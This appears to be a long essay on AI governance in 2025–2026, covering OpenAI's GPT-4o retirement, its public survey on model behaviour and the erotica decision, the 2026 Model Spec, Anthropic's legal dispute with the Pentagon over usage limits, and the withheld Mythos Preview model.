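Users had no notice of GPT-4o's removal in August and 15 days' notice in February. After the August backlash, Platformer had argued for at least several months' notice, except where a model risks catastrophic harm, and noted that Anthropic had kept its Claude 3 models available for two months after announcing their end. When VentureBeat reported the plan to end programmers' access to GPT-4o, OpenAI had announced no date for removing the model from ChatGPT, though it might say that everyone had known since August that the model was unlikely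 to last.

How much notice a company should give before withdrawing a model depends on its reason. If it wants to save money, waiting a few more months does little harm and gives people time to adjust. If the model is dangerous, the company should act quickly and put its effort into helping those who will struggle. OpenAI gave short notice for GPT-4o, even though its stated reason called for a longer period.

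OpenAI seems to have given business customers more consideration. VentureBeat reported that the company expected to give programmers extended notice before removing a model. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations can now use some older models for a limited period while they adapt. This makes sense for a company whose software might break, but the person who cried all morning also needed time to adapt and probably had no account manager to ask for it.

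OpenAI also owed users a straight answer about safety. If it thought GPT-4o encouraged unhealthy reliance, it should have told the people still using it, who could then have disputed the evidence or taken it seriously. If it didn't, it could have said so. Instead, it told them that hardly anyone else used the model, which gave them no way to judge whether they were better off without it.

OpenAI didn't owe these users permanent access to GPT-4o. *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers* asked for a setting that would keep the model available indefinitely, which would oblige OpenAI to maintain every model that some group of customers had grown fond of. Another petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), asked OpenAI to release the model openly. That would have freed users from depending on the company, but nobody could have withdrawn the model or added safeguards to every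 copy if the lawsuits' claims proved true. The petition also made a more modest request for affordable access and a simple interface for people who can't code, which OpenAI could have granted for six months at a price that covered its costs.

OpenAI offered a partial replacement. It said that users' feedback about GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people could now choose a friendlier style and adjust the chatbot's warmth. This probably helped those who missed the tone more than those who missed a particular companion. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, so anyone who had settled on it after losing GPT-4o had to switch models again 26 days later.

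## OpenAI's public survey and the erotica decision

In August 2025, the month GPT-4o's users first revolted, OpenAI published a survey of about 1,000 people on how its models should behave. It changed its rules in response to some answers but declined two things many participants favoured, one of which was erotica for adults. In October it promised to allow erotica after all, but by March 2026 it had shelved the plan, according to news reports.

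### How the survey worked

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that its participants lived in 19 countries. About a third were in the US, and all had to read English. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each, far too few to tell what Kenyans or Chileans want.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI chose requests for which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* reproduces one that asked for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini and allowed explicit language. Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. Three answers represented different opinions about how a chatbot should respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

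OpenAI then had a model rank the same four answers by how well they followed the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Four answers make six pairs, so if the figure counts pairs, a typical participant and the ranker ordered nearly five of the six the same way, compared with the three expected by chance.

This agreement is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI warns that the ranker had learned from data about human preferences, so it may have favoured answers people tend to like, whatever the Spec said. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec could test this. If it still agreed with people 75% of the time, the Spec would explain little of the agreement.

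People's agreement with the ranker also varied by subject, which the average doesn't show. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned these gaps into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording for the Spec, and kept the wording that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the manual method, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported those changes. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect hints of suicide. However, the manual method would not work for a million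 participants, because no researcher could read all their responses.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, also taking safety policy and product plans into account. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

That omission matters because summarising a crowd's views takes a lot of judgement, as a follow-up by some of the same researchers shows. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that participants had rated or written for each request. In one request, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants on average wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral, non-judgemental tone instead of scolding. Hitzig and colleagues cut each list to about four compatible criteria. For this request, they dropped both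 of these and kept a warning about the law and a challenge to the stereotype.

Participants also opposed helping the manager even if the advice stayed within the law, so these members of the public were asking OpenAI to refuse one of its users.

Hitzig and colleagues then tested how well such criteria predicted which of two new answers people would prefer. The criteria's predictions matched the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs but an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time, so a rule that fits the crowd's overall preference may still go against what many of its members want.

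### What OpenAI adopted and declined

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, describes one change OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed general persuasive political content. The new wording allowed political content for a broad or unspecified audience, regardless of the topic, politician or party. Both versions prohibited content that manipulates a particular person or group by exploiting their characteristics. The new wording made clear that a speech attacking a named senator was acceptable if it addressed voters in general.

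Many participants wanted OpenAI to allow more tailored political content. A campaign might, for example, want 50,000 versions of a leaflet, each written for one voter's age, religion and worries. OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting.

OpenAI handled erotica differently, postponing the request rather than rejecting it. According to OwnYourAI, a large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI replied that allowing it fitted its existing plans but first required more research and product work. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) likewise reports substantial support for tailored political content. Neither account gives percentages, so it isn't clear that a majority wanted either.

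By Mill's standard, OpenAI had a better kind of reason for refusing the political content than for refusing erotica. The campaign asks for the leaflets, but the voters who receive them didn't, and the survey's participants couldn't consent for them. An adult who reads erotica mostly affects herself, so the case against supplying it has to depend largely on protecting children who might also get it, or on protecting adults from themselves.

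A reason of the right kind still needs evidence, and the evidence here is mixed. The University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study* (2024) describes an experiment in which messages that GPT-4 tailored to individual readers were persuasive, but not measurably more so than general ones. A much newer model that knew someone's whole chat history might do better. OpenAI had also made the risk harder to judge. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI said it would instead restrict their use in political campaigns and watch for violations. A company that relies on rules to prevent manipulation has a reason to keep them strict, but without such tests, outsiders have less evidence for checking its refusals.

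OpenAI also gave a more general reason for caution. Participants had judged single answers, without considering what would happen if millions of people could get the same thing. For example, they rated erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot.

This is a fair point, since one tailored letter to a neighbour is harmless and 50,000 might not be. But OpenAI designed the survey that way. If it wanted people to weigh effects at scale, it could have described them and asked again, as the organisers of a deliberative poll would. And if a quick ranking of answers is not enough to justify changing the Spec, the 80% agreement doesn't show that the public supports it either.

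### How the erotica plan came and went

OpenAI had been moving towards erotica for some time. In February 2025 it revised the Model Spec so that the only sexual content it prohibited outright was content involving minors, according to Wilkins in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. But the same version still told the model not to respond with erotica or gore, and survey participants judged answers to requests based on that rule. Wilkins describes users who spent months begging Altman to relax the rule.

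In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults, under the slogan "treat adult users like adults" (Fortune, 2025). Rivals such as Elon Musk's xAI already offered sexually explicit companions. Less than two months before the announcement, OpenAI had said it needed more research.

When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", Fortune (2025) reported. He compared the plan to R-rated films, which only adults may watch, and said OpenAI still wouldn't allow content that harmed others.

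Altman wasn't elected, which is a good reason for him not to impose his morals on adults. But it doesn't show that he should supply whatever they want, because he wasn't elected to do that either. Adults who wanted erotica could get it from a competitor, so a refusal by OpenAI would have been more like a bookshop choosing not to stock a book than a censor banning it.

The critics had different objections. 404 Media reported that the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, opposed erotic roleplay with chatbots, even for adults. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, thought people were confusing erotica with romantic relationships. The relationships worried her more because they could leave users vulnerable to the company that runs the chatbot. The withdrawal of GPT-4o supports her argument somewhat, since people who loved a companion on the model suffered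 when OpenAI removed it. By her reasoning, a company might safely sell erotic fiction like the Santorini novella while refusing to offer chatbots as romantic partners.

OpenAI's own advisers and some of its staff opposed the plan too, and errors in the company's age checks delayed it. Any system that guesses users' ages can mistake children for adults or adults for children, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 million of them children. If the system mistakes 5% of the children for adults, 500,000 children can get erotica. A stricter test might miss only 1% of the children, or 100,000. But if it also mistakes 20% of the adults for children, 18 million adults will have to prove their age, perhaps by uploading a passport.

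These numbers are invented, but anyone running a real system would face the same choice. Engineers can measure how many children each setting lets through, but they have no special knowledge of how many would be acceptable. Asking the public that question would have been much more useful than asking whether the novella was well written.

OpenAI was still working on its adult version of ChatGPT in January 2026, but by March news reports said it had shelved the erotica. The Model Spec's revision that October doesn't seem to have revived the plan, since Newsroom America's detailed summary of the changes, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), mentions no new rule on erotica.

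OpenAI was probably right to stop if it couldn't keep children out. Its motives are less clear. It presumably gave up some revenue to competitors, which is a point in its favour, but it was also facing lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, and erotica that reached children would have made its position worse. The version of the Model Spec behind the survey listed protecting OpenAI's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm as a goal, alongside preventing serious harm to people (OpenAI, 2025). The October 2025 version kept this goal (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI is honest about it, but it means a refusal under the Spec may be protecting the public, the company or both.

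### What asking the public commits a company to

OpenAI's survey belongs one level above the bottom of the Democracy Levels framework, Ovadya and colleagues' scale of how much power a company hands over. Participants informed the company, but OpenAI chose the subjects, wrote the requests, interpreted the rankings and decided what to change.

To reach the next level, OpenAI would have had to give the public some power over the Spec. For example, it could have announced in advance that any proposal with 60% support would enter the Spec after three months unless a named committee vetoed it and published its reasons. The committee might well have vetoed tailored political content, and it might also have vetoed erotica until the age checks worked. But it would have had to explain those decisions by a fixed date, and users would have known whom to argue with.

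OpenAI was right not to make this survey binding. The sample was small, the participants hadn't deliberated, and nobody had asked them about the actual rules. Giving a public process binding power is a good idea only if the process is good enough to use it. Anthropic's public consultation wasn't binding either, but the company did train a test model on the resulting principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that this model did as well on tests of knowledge and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and showed less social bias. A comparison like that can teach people more about how their proposals would affect a model than a change in wording can.

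Asking people what they want doesn't by itself create a duty to do it. If I ask a friend which flat to rent without promising to take her advice, she has no grounds for complaint if I choose another. Macron got into trouble with the French climate convention because he had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but OpenAI made no such promise.

A company that consults the public usually wants legitimacy as well as advice. OpenAI wrote that a key goal of the survey was to increase the legitimacy of how it shapes its models, and it opened its report by saying that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. A friend's advice about which flat to rent doesn't make my choice more legitimate. A company that claims legitimacy from people's answers owes them more than I owe my friend. Otherwise, it could ask everyone, follow only the answers it liked, and cite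 the survey as public support.

A developer that refuses a public request should at least reply to what people said, with reasons they can dispute. OpenAI did fairly well here. It published its method, its data, a list of the study's weaknesses and the main proposals it had declined. But it didn't say what evidence about political targeting would change its mind, or when it expected to finish its research on erotica.

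OpenAI could also have explained its worry about mass political targeting to the participants and asked whether they still wanted the tailored content. It could have done this in a session like the follow-up study, in which Hitzig and colleagues asked 685 returning participants to rank more answers. If most had changed their minds, OpenAI's refusal would have had much better support. If they hadn't, OpenAI could still have refused, since the people at risk were mostly elsewhere, but it couldn't have said that the participants had overlooked the danger.

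A stricter test is whether the public's answers ever led a company to do something it wouldn't have done anyway, and none of the three decisions described here clearly passes. OpenAI presented the new political wording as a clarification of what it already allowed, it already intended to permit erotica, and it refused the tailored content. One survey isn't enough to conclude that OpenAI never listens, particularly if most people already agreed with it. But in March 2026, OpenAI described collective alignment as a way "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, which would require the public to do more than inform OpenAI's decisions.

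### What the 2026 Model Spec leaves to users

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover.

Under this version, most rules are defaults that users and outside developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules, so the model should adapt its style to each person's preferences. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*) distinguishes weak defaults, which context alone can override, from stronger ones, which the user has to override explicitly.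 Objectivity is one of the stronger defaults. A user can ask for a one-sided essay, but the model shouldn't slant its answer because it guesses the user would like that. This would rule out much of what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025.

The new Spec also warns the model against acting as a trustee, because privately deciding what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it shouldn't act as if she has already changed her mind just because it predicts she will. Mill would have treated the man at the risky bridge in much the same way.

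Only OpenAI can set the highest level of rules, which it calls root level. These rules appear only in the Spec, and neither developers nor users can override them. They cover matters such as exposing private personal information and breaking the law. Developers decide what their applications do within these rules, and users direct the model within the limits set by both OpenAI and the developer. A user can therefore reject the model's advice about her email, but she can't override a root-level rule that she considers paternalistic.

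In its report on the 2025 survey, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt public proposals that concerned higher levels of this hierarchy. The public therefore has least influence over the rules that users can't change for themselves. A decent argument for this is that some root-level rules protect third parties, and a majority of users shouldn't be able to vote away a stranger's privacy. Burke argued similarly for protecting Catholics from Bristol's voters. But this is a reason not to let a simple majority decide such rules, and it applies equally whether OpenAI or an independent body writes them.

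Mowshowitz thinks the new version of the Spec resembles the old one in practice, and that many of its new examples are too obvious to help with difficult cases. If he is right, users will often find it hard to tell whether a doubtful refusal followed the Spec. Constantin reports that OpenAI has invited the public to say where it disagrees with the balance the Spec strikes. Users who object to a default can usually change it in their own chats, but only OpenAI can change a root-level rule.

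## The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Participants in OpenAI's survey could not make the company do anything. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), a customer with far more power and a much better claim to speak for the public. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

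### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always excluded the two that later caused the dispute.

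Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and had no technical means of stopping uses that these limits forbade. The Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a danger at the time. After 18 months of vetting, it gave the company a top-secret clearance while the limits were in force.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services with a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause.

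Amodei gave different reasons for the two remaining limits. He wrote to the Pentagon that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. The weapons objection resembles a doctor's professional refusal, and the Pentagon could check Claude's reliability by testing it. The surveillance objection is closer to a refusal of conscience, since much of the worry is that Claude would be too effective at surveillance.

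Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", Fortune (2026) reported.

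The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. The two sides still couldn't agree on wording. Anthropic told Fortune that the Pentagon's last offer came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will. The two sides may also have meant different things by the same terms. A ban on "mass surveillance" leaves much unsettled until someone decides whether it covers, for example, an agency searching the location records of a million people that it bought legally.

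Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He had also repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

### The ban and the replacement

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant a firm selling boots to the army couldn't use Claude for its payroll.

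Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives," would decide the future of the armed forces. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official whose four-page memorandum gave the reasons for it, sent Amodei more contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, one of which requires challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. No other American company had received such a designation by September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC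 v. U.S. Department of War*.

### What Judge Lin decided

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the ban, the boycott by contractors and the designation while the case continued. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", and her order left it free to do so. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

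Her final ruling came on 27 August. Its main finding was that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for what it said. To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet.

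Lin thought the government's own documents settled the question of motive. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government replied that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was a sufficient explanation. But it also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract. Lin pointed out that, by this reasoning, the government would have considered Anthropic a risk even if it had accepted the term.

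She also found that the government had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond, and that a hearing would have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version has to pass the Pentagon's tests before it replaces the old one. In court the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down, and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

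Finally, Lin held that the designation broke the 2010 law Hegseth had cited in the California case. Congress passed that law to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Lin threw out Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures and cancelled the designation under the 2010 law.

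Anthropic won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California because of how the government punished it, so the ruling is little help in judging whether it was right to refuse. Judge Lin did not decide whether a supplier should be able to limit lawful military use of its product, or whether Anthropic's two limits were wise. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier, and her ruling would not have stopped it from quietly moving to a company with more convenient terms.

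### The case in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic. In April it declined to suspend the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon gets vital technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

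The two courts were looking at different actions under different laws:

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | The ban across the government, the boycott by contractors and the designation under the 2010 law | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
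| Main reason the court found for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that its motives didn't matter under the 2018 law. They accepted that Anthropic had no switch for turning Claude off, but reasoned that it shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deceptive and subversive acts, not the open enforcement of a restriction.

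The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that Amodei had published a long essay on the subject in January, without any retaliation. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused the term, according to passages quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). This is a good argument, but Amodei refused the term and criticized the government in the same public statement, so the timing can't fully establish which one prompted the response. Lin's explanation fits the boycott better, because a disagreement about a contract term gives the Pentagon a reason to stop using Claude itself, but not to stop a boot-maker from using it for payroll.

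Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different measures. Other agencies may use Claude, and military suppliers may deal with Anthropic on unrelated work, but the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from what its contractors supply to them. The government's appeal against the March injunction was still open in October. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In a Lawfare article that November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had since 2018 reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

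### The argument against a private veto

The government's best argument is about democratic accountability and doesn't depend on Claude having a secret switch. Congress decides what the military may do, the president commands it, and voters can remove both, as Bristol's voters could remove Burke. If something is lawful, the people the country chose to make these decisions have allowed it, or at least haven't forbidden it. A company that adds its own prohibitions is changing the rules of war and surveillance without having been elected.

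Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he says it can't expect to profit from being built into military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations."

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, as Amodei (2026) said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. This matters because officers plan around the tools they have, and a restriction that looked harmless when they signed the contract may turn out to cover something urgent. They may also have to guess what it covers, since words like "autonomous" have no settled meaning.

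Michael's most worrying claim was that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. This is a bad arrangement, though Lin saw it as part of the ordinary negotiation over usage terms and Anthropic presumably meant it as a concession. Officers can plan around a fixed rule they know in advance, but if they have to call an executive while missiles are in the air, that executive becomes part of the chain of command.

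Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports cited in the Washington case connect this with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The record doesn't show what the executive was worried about, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to the use. Still, an officer might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would ask its next question before an operation instead of after it.

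The argument also applies to companies with other politics. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if another supplier, just as sincere and unelected, refused to let the military use its model to defend a particular ally or enforce a court order the supplier's founder dislikes.

### Replies

The simplest reply is that Anthropic had no veto, because it could withhold only its own product. Hegseth said as much when he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors. As for Thayer's point about embedding, Anthropic's limits had been there from the beginning, and the Pentagon wanted to change the terms. Mill thought people take on obligations when they encourage others to rely on them, but Anthropic had only encouraged the Pentagon to rely on a model with two restrictions.

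This reply works because the Pentagon was asking as a customer. If it had used a legal power to command Anthropic, the company would have needed a far stronger justification for disobeying. Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, but he didn't use it. If he had, Anthropic could have challenged the order in court, and the judges would have had to consider whether the government can compel a company to drop such limits.

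Lin similarly thought the government deserves more leeway when it manages its own contracts than when it regulates everyone else. She thought the ban and the boycott went well beyond managing a contract.

Amodei's argument about outdated law is a reply to the claim that "lawful" means "approved by the people's representatives". Suppose an analyst needs a day to piece together one person's movements, friends and opinions from records the government may lawfully hold. A thousand analysts could then cover about 250,000 people in a working year. If a model needs one minute per person, a thousand copies running day and night could cover all 340 million Americans in about eight months. These figures are invented, but they show how a practical limit on surveillance can disappear while the law stays the same. Legislators may not have banned surveillance by AI on this scale because they never imagined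 it.

The government can answer that Congress, not companies, should fill gaps in the law. That's right as a permanent arrangement. But Congress can overrule a supplier's restriction later, while a database about everyone in the country may be hard to get rid of. This argument for restrictions is weaker for autonomous weapons, which people have debated for years. Anthropic's case there rests on reliability, so it should be willing to drop the limit once tests show that Claude, or a successor, is reliable enough.

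The third reply is that the government's wishes aren't the same as the public's. Hegseth claimed to speak for the American people, but nobody voted on this clause, and voters choose a president for many reasons at once. In Maskin and Tirole's model, elections improve decisions most when voters are likely to learn how a decision turned out before they vote again. Much of the government's use of AI for surveillance is secret, so voters often won't learn about it before the next election and may never find out.

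The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only brief supporting the Pentagon. The objections came from well beyond one company or party, but people who file legal briefs, like those who sign petitions to save GPT-4o, are not a random sample of the public.

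Even if most Americans agreed with Anthropic, that wouldn't make it their representative. An elected government still has a better claim to speak for them, although a weaker one than Hegseth implied. Anthropic's position is strongest when it claims only that it won't supply its own product for two uses that could badly harm third parties. Its position is much weaker if it claims to be deciding what the military may do.

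### What OpenAI's agreement changed

If OpenAI gave the Pentagon everything Anthropic had refused, the refusal prevented very little, though it may have caused some delay and whatever harm comes from using a worse model. Anthropic can still say it didn't want to take part, but it can't claim to have protected Americans from surveillance done with another company's model.

OpenAI's arrival also weakens the government's case. Because a replacement was available the same day, the Pentagon could have dropped Anthropic without calling it a threat to national security. Officials didn't always act as if they believed it was one. By April they were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

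The refusal was expensive, which is fairly good evidence that Anthropic cared about the two limits, though not that Amodei was right about surveillance or weapons. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown that spring, and a famous refusal may well attract customers. But Lin's injunction was already protecting the company by then, and Amodei couldn't have counted on an injunction when he refused.

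It is unclear whether OpenAI's terms protected the same limits. The California ruling mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on. Amodei called it "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published, and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". He may be right, but he runs a rival company that had just lost the Pentagon as a customer.

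A contract clause that only promises to obey existing law would add no protection where Amodei thinks the law is out of date. A technical safeguard that makes the model refuse could protect people better than Anthropic's contract did, because Anthropic had no way of knowing whether the Pentagon broke it. But a safeguard that blocked lawful requests would also be a more effective veto than the one Hegseth objected to. In his January memorandum, Hegseth demanded that every AI supplier allow "any lawful use". So either OpenAI's protections prohibit only what the law already prohibits, or the Pentagon gave OpenAI something it had denied Anthropic.

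OpenAI may also find it harder to insist on limits in future. According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the next supplier to refuse a term like this will know that the Pentagon can impose that designation as well as take its business elsewhere.

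## Anthropic's withheld models

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, it announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It said it didn't plan a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In November it paused the general release of all its new frontier models, its most capable ones. These decisions shut out nearly everyone else, and unlike the Pentagon, most of those people had no contract or lawyers.

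### What Mythos Preview could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many of them.

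Defenders and attackers would both want such a model, much as honest buyers and murderers both wanted Mill's poisons. Anthropic let some defenders use it first. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were all to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

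Anthropic offered these organisations up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. A scan in which the model read ten million tokens and wrote one million would cost $375. Many small companies could afford that, but they missed out because Anthropic hadn't chosen them.

The restriction could only delay public access to models this capable. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. So the benefit of withholding Mythos Preview depends mostly on how many flaws the chosen organisations could fix before then.

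Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, and David Lie called Anthropic's decision to withhold the model "evidence of seriousness" in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), but said the public had been given very little to judge it by. Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, in a sample of 198. That figure doesn't show how often the model reported flaws in sound code. If 900 of every 1,000 reports are real, an amateur could do a great deal of damage with them. If only 100 are real, an expert still has to pick them out, and the case for withholding the model is weaker.

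Schneier and Lie also noted that a security company, Aisle, had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. If people could already find such flaws with public models, withholding Mythos Preview prevented less harm. But a flaw is easier to find once you know which program it is in, so the smaller models might not have found these flaws without that hint. Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two. It was probably a real advance, though outsiders couldn't tell how large.

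### Who got access

Starting with the biggest software companies made sense, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw, it can protect everyone who uses the program. But hospitals, factories and regional banks also run specialised software that these companies don't make. Schneier and Lie thought Mythos Preview would probably be worse at finding flaws in such software by itself, but that an attacker who knew the field could compensate. They wanted researchers in these fields to have access too, since fifty companies couldn't replace everyone else's expertise.

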